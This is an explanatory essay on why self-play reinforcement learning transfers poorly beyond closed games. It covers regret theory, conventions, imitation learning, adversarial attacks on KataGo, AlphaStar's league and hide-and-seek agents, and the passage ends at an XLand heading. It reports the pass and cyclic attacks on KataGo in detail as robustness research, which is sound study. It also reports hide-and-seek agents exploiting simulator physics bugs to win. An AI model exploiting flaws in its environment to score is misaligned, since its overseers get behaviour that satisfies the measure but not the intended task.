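# Why self-play mastery in closed games transfers poorly to open environments

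## Self-play, imitation and the four ways a setting can change

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as its opponents, partners or task-setters. The idea dates from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, used self-play to bring a backgammon program to the level of human experts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the method from there to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games of Go and won 100 games to zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Results outside such games have been less consistent. Agents that play very well against themselves often do worse when the partners, the physics, the task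 or the standard of success differ from those in training. Researchers disagree about how general the problem is.

### Learning from a score and learning from examples

Most self-play systems use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. An agent (the program that acts) observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from what it observes, now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and the agent tries again, often millions of times.

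In a two-player game, the reward also depends on the other player, so the agent needs an opponent. In self-play, that opponent is a version of the agent itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as playing against its newest network. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played about 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. In both cases, the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent, so the games stay close and small changes in strategy affect the results.

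Self-play can work with a very simple training method. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information. It was trained without human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

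Generals.io, like chess and Go, is a closed game, meaning it has fixed rules, a simulator that reproduces it perfectly and an exact score. In chess, AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game with hidden information can also be closed. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, but a computer can deal as many hands as training requires and count the chips exactly. An open environment is a setting where training does not fully specify the partners, the physics, the tasks or the standard of success. For example, nobody has an exact formula for how a self-driving car should weigh speed against the law and human life.

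Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, though researchers also use the term for copying a machine expert. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, collects pairs of situations and actions from a demonstrator and trains a network to predict the action from the situation. It needs no reward, which helps when a task is easier to show than to score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

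### The guarantee for two players with opposed interests

The mathematical basis for self-play covers only a particular class of games. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium, provided that strategies may include randomising. Such a game also has a value, the average result that each side can guarantee by playing an equilibrium strategy, whatever the other does. If the players take turns on the better side, the value is zero, and a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average.

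Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Every move wins, loses and ties equally often against it, so every opponent averages zero. If a player drifts to 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 a round on average. That 0.25 is the drifting player's exploitability, the most an opponent can win per round on average against a fixed strategy. But the equilibrium strategy also averages zero against weak opponents, even one who always plays rock.

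Why should self-play find such strategies? The usual argument goes through regret. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight and held throughout, would have earned, minus what the player really earned. Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected winnings when strategy x meets strategy y; player 2 wins −u(x, y). Let S be player 1's total winnings over the T rounds, and let X and Y be the two players' average strategies. Holding one strategy against all of the opponent's T strategies earns the same as playing it T times against their average. So the two regrets are

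R1 = T × (the maximum of u(x, Y) over all x) − S

R2 = S − T × (the minimum of u(X, y) over all y)

Add them, and S disappears, because what player 1 won is exactly what player 2 lost:

(R1 + R2) / T = (the maximum of u(x, Y)) − (the minimum of u(X, y))

The right-hand side is the most anyone could win against Y, minus the least X could win against anyone. Both the result of X against Y and the value of the game lie between those two numbers. So neither player can gain more than (R1 + R2)/T by switching from the average strategy, and neither average can fall short of the value by more than that. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) states this result as a theorem and credits it to Freund and Schapire (1999).

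Regret must still be kept growing more slowly than T. Standard learning rules keep it on the order of the square root of T, according to *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021). If each player's regret were exactly the square root of T, the gap would be 0.2 after a hundred rounds and 0.02 after ten thousand.

The average strategy becomes safe, but the latest strategy may not. Suppose two copies start with rock and each then plays whatever beats the other's last move. Both go to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. After 300 rounds, every round has been a tie and each copy has played each move 100 times. No fixed move would have earned more than zero, so regret is zero, and the average strategy is the perfect one. But the strategy in round 300 is "always scissors", which always loses to rock.

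### What the guarantee omits

The theorem covers finite training, because its formula includes the gap, but it assumes the regrets are known, and in a large game nobody knows them. Regret compares the learner with every possible strategy, including those neither copy ever tried. Go has about 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions. Training covers a tiny fraction of them, and a neural network has to extrapolate to the rest. Large systems also don't usually play the average strategy used in the proof. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's parameters played better than the latest network, but averaging parameters is not the same as averaging strategies. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, all lack formal game-theoretic proofs of their effectiveness.

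With more than two players, the guarantee fails even if training is perfect. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Three players are in equilibrium when they stand 120 degrees apart, but the pattern can be rotated to any angle. If Ann and Carl compute the equilibrium with Ann at 0 degrees, Bob at 120 and Carl at 240, but Bob computes one rotated by 100 degrees, he stands at 220. Each player has computed a correct equilibrium, yet Bob and Carl end up 20 degrees apart. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

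Self-play can still work without this guarantee, though. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, which learned six-player poker by self-play without human data and then defeated elite professionals. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) describes six-player poker as highly adversarial, which suggests that the number of players matters less than whether they have something to coordinate on. The proof also extends to two-player games in which interests are almost opposed. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the two players' payoffs add up to at most a small amount δ instead of zero, their average strategies still end up within 2δ of equilibrium.

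Giving the players shared interests is a much larger change. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1. If one keeps left and the other right, they crash and each gets −5. Suppose also that two populations train separately, and one settles on the left and the other on the right. Within each population, every driver gets 1 at every meeting, has no regret and could only lose by switching alone, so each population is perfect by its own measure. But a left-hand driver among the right-hand ones gets −5 every time, and mixing the populations half and half lowers the average to −2. Randomising protected a player in rock-paper-scissors, but here tossing a coin at each meeting guarantees an average of only −2, and no strategy guarantees more.

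Keeping left is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if others follow it too. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) found the same with learning agents. They trained groups of ten on a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −5 for hitting another agent, and repeated the training 20 times. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did badly when moved into a group with the opposite convention. Such incompatible equilibria also matter a good deal in the board game Diplomacy.

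Twenty observations of the existing group, two for each agent, were enough to guide self-play to the local convention. Behavioural cloning on the same observations did not produce a competent driver. The observations were enough to select between two ways of driving, but the agent had to learn to drive through self-play.

### What goes wrong with copying

More data would help the clone, but copying has other limits, including the demonstrator's skill. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define the aim of imitation as doing nearly as well as the expert, and they don't assume that the expert plays optimally. Meeting that aim doesn't require the learner to outperform the people it copies. In practice, clones often do worse than those people, as Bakhtin and colleagues report for chess, Go and Diplomacy.

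The other limit is compounding error. A clone learns from the situations its demonstrator got into. One mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples and is more likely to make another mistake. The standard bound, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), is that a clone that errs with probability e in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²e mistakes over T steps of its own. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the clone would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average if mistakes had no consequences. With compounding, the bound is 10, because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake and that mistake can lead to errors on every later step.

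Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, add the answers to the data and retrain. If the expert could recover from a slip within a few steps, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to T rather than T². But an expert must be available throughout training.

Without that help, the severity of the problem depends on the task. Foster and colleagues show that the error grows linearly with the length of the task, rather than quadratically, if the expert doesn't randomise and the network can represent the expert, uses the same rule at every step and trains on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The error need not grow at all if the total reward also stays within a fixed range. Robots may fare worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of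 Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, simple smooth clones can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Predicting several actions at once reduced the error in their simulations, and they prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit it too. *Physical AI* also notes robot tasks that were solved by learning from recorded human demonstrations but not by the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison.

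### Four changes under one name

Transfer is how much of its performance a trained agent keeps after a specified change of setting. The claim that self-play transfers poorly conflates at least four such changes, and transfer fails for different reasons in each.

In theory, new opponents are the mildest change. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an exact equilibrium strategy, so an agent that loses badly to an unfamiliar style was not playing one. Its training left a gap that better training could in principle close.

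Even a perfectly trained agent can fail with new partners, because it lacks information about them. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained pairs in which a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, with 20 symbols to choose from. A pair could settle on any of 6,840 incompatible languages, all equally good, and further practice within that pair gives no clue to the language of another. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

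Changing the physics or rules creates a different game, and a solution to the old game may not work in the new one. If rock's win over scissors scores 2 points instead of 1, the old equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. The new equilibrium plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Robots face the same problem whenever they move from a simulator to the real world. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that simulations taught the arms basic physics but missed the details of touching surfaces, so screwing on a bottle cap still took real-world experience.

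The fourth change is to a new task or to one with no exact score. An agent may have learned skills that the new task doesn't require, and without a computable score, self-play has nothing definite to improve. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed self-play with large language models (LLMs) and found the work concentrated in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Creative writing and forming scientific hypotheses had received much less attention.

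Researchers disagree about the general claim. In 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta, "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily." *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* treats it as an open question whether self-play can improve language models, since most language tasks are at least partly cooperative. But *SPIRAL* reports that language models trained by self-play on simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a miniature poker, improved by up to 10% on eight reasoning benchmarks and did better than models trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. *SCOPE* (2026) also reports gains that transfer from self-play on open-ended tasks, with the model grading answers against written criteria.

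These findings don't flatly contradict one another, because they concern different changes. *SPIRAL* changed the task, and its models had already learned from human text before they began self-play. Its result has little bearing on whether an agent can cooperate with a stranger. A Go program that meets an odd style of play faces only new opponents, while a robot footballer faces new physics and may also face new opponents. Each case of good or bad transfer is evidence only about whichever of the four changes it involves.

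## Go and StarCraft II: very strong play that unusual opponents can beat

A Go program that plays an unfamiliar opponent faces the mildest of the four changes, because the board, rules and scoring are the same as in training. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Since 2017, self-play programs have played far better than any human, but people who have learned one particular trick can beat many of them.

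### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters. It improved by repeating a cycle of search, play and training (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

The network receives the current position and the few before it. It returns a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points, plus passing) and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

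A tree search then improves on this first guess. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. At every step it takes the move with the highest score, where the score is

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

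Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to the moves in some position. Move A has had 80 of them, with a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has had 4, with a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0, so it scores 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.2. The next simulation tries B, even though A has a higher average value so far.

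When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the average for each move that led there. The search visits moves more often if their averages stay high. After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability. AlphaGo Zero picked its first 30 moves at random according to these probabilities, to keep the games varied, and then played the most-visited move.

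The same network and search play both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Every position then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities, π, and the result, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and value v to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − (the sum over all moves of π × log p)

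The first term of the loss is smallest when the predicted value matches the game's result, and the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The loss also includes a small penalty on large parameters. A new network began generating the self-play games only after it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to produce immediately what previously took 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from that improved guess. The rules decide who wins each game, so the result is a check from outside the network, although every game is between two copies of it.

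### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, but the two programs differed in their networks and search as well as their training. To isolate the effect of self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human moves in games from the KGS Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. Yet the self-play program was beating the one trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

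The human examples were amateur games, so better ones might have narrowed the gap in strength. Still, the network that was worse at predicting people was better at winning. (The paper is inconsistent about another measure, predicting who won professional games. Its text favours the human-trained network and its table favours the self-play one.)

Starting from human games didn't prevent superhuman play, either. AlphaGo Master used largely the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating people and kept some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Removing search made a much larger difference, lowering AlphaGo Zero's rating from 5,185 to 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

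AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some new ones. Human beginners learn early about ladders, chains of threatened captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then reported that AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, reached superhuman strength in each of chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

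### The cyclic attack on KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but David Wu's open-source program KataGo uses the same kind of training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) targeted KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which could no longer learn.

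The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy. The researchers instead let the adversary use KataGo's network to predict replies during its search, without giving it access to that network's parameters. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions with more and more search.

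The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass in positions that counted as losses for KataGo under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers blocked such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it found a much more serious weakness.

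In the cyclic attack, the adversary first establishes a small group inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

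More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (tree-search simulations) per move. At that setting KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

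The adversary isn't good at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

### Does an attack built for one program matter?

One could object that we can learn little from this about ordinary opponents. The adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single graphics processor, and could query KataGo's network throughout. Hardly any opponent has such an advantage. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The attack also seemed specific to KataGo. The same adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

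Those figures probably understate the shared weakness, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. A human could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The same method beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players used it against ELF OpenGo and other programs.

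The trick has since become well known among players. In August 2026 the champion Ke Jie, who had once lost to AlphaGo, said in a live stream that people could now beat the best programs, even after giving them nine handicap stones, by pretending to be stupid and playing messy moves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported this in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

So the attack was easy to copy once found, though finding it took considerable resources. The objection holds for opponents who don't know the attack, since they will lose to KataGo as heavily as before. Years of wins against such opponents had therefore not revealed the weakness.

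### Why the guarantee doesn't prevent this

The result is compatible with the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, because KataGo's training stopped well short of equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of games gains 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game on average, out of a possible 1. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, meaning the most any opponent could gain against it on average, is therefore at least 0.946.

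Millions of self-play games didn't remove this weakness, probably mainly because a self-play program learns only from positions that its own games reach. AlphaGo Zero's training added random noise to the move probabilities, but the search could still reject moves that looked bad. The cyclic attack requires a long series of moves that look bad until near the end. If it takes 20 such moves and the program plays each with a probability of 1 in 100, the full series would occur once in 10^40 games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

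Large rings do sometimes form by chance in self-play, but the opponent is a copy with the same weakness, so it is unlikely to attack the ring correctly. If the ring's owner then wins, the result reinforces the estimate that the ring was safe, even if correct play would have captured it.

Wu has suggested that the type of network also contributes. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. That works for a chain with two ends, but around a ring the total can include the same liberties twice, making the group look safer than it is. A more complicated method would avoid the error, but Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely rewards learning one.

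### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

If KataGo loses to cyclic attacks because it has seen too few of them, adding examples to its training should help. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

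*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was to use later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more cyclic positions. Another was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

For the third defence, they tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the resulting program played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

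They then trained adversaries against each program. The table gives the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
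| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defended programs also resisted the attacks used in their training well. Defending against a known attack took much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side.

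But the programs didn't learn to handle rings in general. Most of the successful new attacks still captured a ring, with a different size, shape or set of stones inside it, and a human could defend against all the versions in much the same way. KataGo's December 2023 network also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an attack without a ring. It gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position.

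The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the sole cause. The transformer program even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Their experiment can't confirm this because the transformer program also learned by self-play, so the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. A shortage of rings in training can't explain everything either, because the nine-round program had met a great many of them. The evidence fits a combination of causes, in which self-play rarely produces the dangerous positions and the network generalises poorly from those it does see.

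### Circular strategies and AlphaStar's league

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might work better. DeepMind had already used such a population for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other in real time while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10^26, and a game takes thousands of steps.

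Strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a circle. In a simplified example, an early attack defeats a player who has put everything into economic growth. Heavy defences stop the early attack, but they use so many resources that a player who concentrates on growth eventually wins. A program that trains only against its latest copy could go round this circle indefinitely, like the two copies playing rock-paper-scissors, beating its predecessor every time without becoming stronger overall. AlphaGo Zero's developers did not see this happen in Go, although Go has a similar circle in which the amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur.

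One remedy is to train the program against an equal mixture of all its earlier versions, so that it keeps its ability to beat them. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture approaches an equilibrium. AlphaStar's developers modified this idea by creating a league with three kinds of agent.

The main agents, which were meant to become the final players, trained against themselves and against past members of the league, most often those that beat them. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The developers periodically reset both kinds of exploiter so they would try different strategies. With twelve agents training for 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 distinct players.

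A main exploiter resembles the adversary trained against KataGo, except that its target keeps learning and can correct the weakness.

To measure what each component contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with parts of the system removed, using one map and one pairing of the game's three races. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of an agent that also played against past versions. But plain self-play led to much more forgetting. The agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

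### Removing the human data

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar relied heavily on human games. Every agent was first trained to imitate the players in recorded matches. Reinforcement learning then added a KL penalty, which grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. The imitator thus served as an anchor policy, a model of human behaviour that the agent is penalized for straying from. In some games, the agent was also rewarded for following a strategy from a human match, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings.

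The developers give an example of why the agent needed human games. Suppose it has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so trial and error will lead it back to ground units. It would have to perform thousands of actions correctly before aircraft became useful. The agent learns from human games that the strategy exists and roughly how to carry it out.

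The experiments without human data support this explanation:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---:|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies from human matches | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418, so the agent without human data was worse than the "very easy" opponent. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator added only 84 points to the imitator's rating. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to the imitator, raised the rating by another 380.

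These runs were short, so they don't rule out learning StarCraft through self-play alone. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent reached superhuman play without human data, so hidden information doesn't always make such data necessary. But StarCraft is harder to explore than Go. AlphaGo Zero chose among at most 362 moves, and its search supplied an improved training target for every position. AlphaStar had vastly more possible actions and learned without such a search.

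The developers also tested AlphaStar against people on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. The agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players, with an average rating of 3,699. The final agents ranked above 99.8%, with ratings between 5,835 and 6,275 depending on the race they played.

It isn't clear how well AlphaStar would have resisted a determined attacker. It played anonymously, so its opponents couldn't study it and prepare, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't directly measure its vulnerability in repeated play. Results within the league were encouraging, as the main exploiters became less successful over time and the main agents improved against separately trained opponents that followed particular human strategies. But researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they froze the program and used thousands of GPU-days to search for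 a way to beat it, and AlphaStar's published evaluation included no comparable test of the final agents.

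## Hide-and-seek, wrestling and XLand: trying competitive skills on new tasks

Researchers tested KataGo and AlphaStar at the games they had trained on, but competing at one game might also teach skills that help with a different task. A wrestler, for example, has to learn to balance, which is useful outside the ring. Three projects tested this idea in simulated physical worlds between 2017 and 2021. All three found some transfer, and the project that varied the tasks as well as the opponents found the widest transfer.

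### Sumo wrestlers in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete in four contests: a race past an opponent, a blocking game, a penalty shoot-out and sumo. The bodies included four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 motorised joints. In sumo, an agent earned 1,000 points for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The loser lost 1,000 points, and both agents lost 1,000 in a draw.

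A body that moves at random almost never wins such a contest, so at first it has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore added a small reward at every step for the basics. For wrestlers, this meant standing up and staying near the centre of the ring. If s is the reward for a step and R is the result of the contest, the agent received

α × s at each step, plus (1 − α) × R at the end

The weight α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, after which only the result counted. When α was one half, a win was worth 500 points.

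The agents then learned skills that the reward did not specify. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Runners ducked under a blocker's raised arm, and penalty takers feinted left and right. Agents that kept the step-by-step reward throughout training did worse. The wrestlers among them just stood up and moved towards the centre, and lost clearly to the others.

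To test transfer, the researchers took a humanoid wrestler, removed its opponent and hit it with gusts of wind every 50 steps. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. The table gives the average number of steps before each fell, out of a maximum of 500.

| Strength of gusts | Wrestler | Walker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
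| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walkers in the lighter winds, but only about 30% longer in the strongest. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Competitive Self Play*, exaggerates the difference by saying that walkers "would fall over immediately".

It's also hard to credit the advantage to competition itself. A gust is much like an opponent's shove, and only the wrestler had been shoved constantly in training, while the walker had never been shoved at all. An agent trained alone to withstand random shoves might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

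### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders played against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked it could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects.

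The two teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders locked boxes together to make forts.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the forts.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the fort.
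6. Hiders locked every box before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depended on a quirk of the simulator, which let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If the agent was gripping the box it stood on, the box moved too. Hiders also learned to flee the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics.

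Self-play rewards any strategy that wins, whether it uses a ramp cleverly or exploits a bug. A seeker that learns to ride boxes gets better at this simulator, but the trick wouldn't work with a real box.

### The transfer suite

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the hide-and-seek agents could learn five new tasks faster or better than two other groups. They compared them with networks that started from random parameters and with agents that had first trained alone on a curiosity reward. That reward was 0.1/√N for reaching a state for the Nth time, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first.

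| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes had gone left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
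| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

Hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek didn't help agents with shelter construction, the task most like building a fort. The researchers also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two construction tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. So the small advantage on the blueprint task probably didn't come from learning to build forts.

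Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to use outside it. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that an agent can perform an impressive sequence of actions in one game without having a general skill it can apply to another.

### XLand: changing the goals as well

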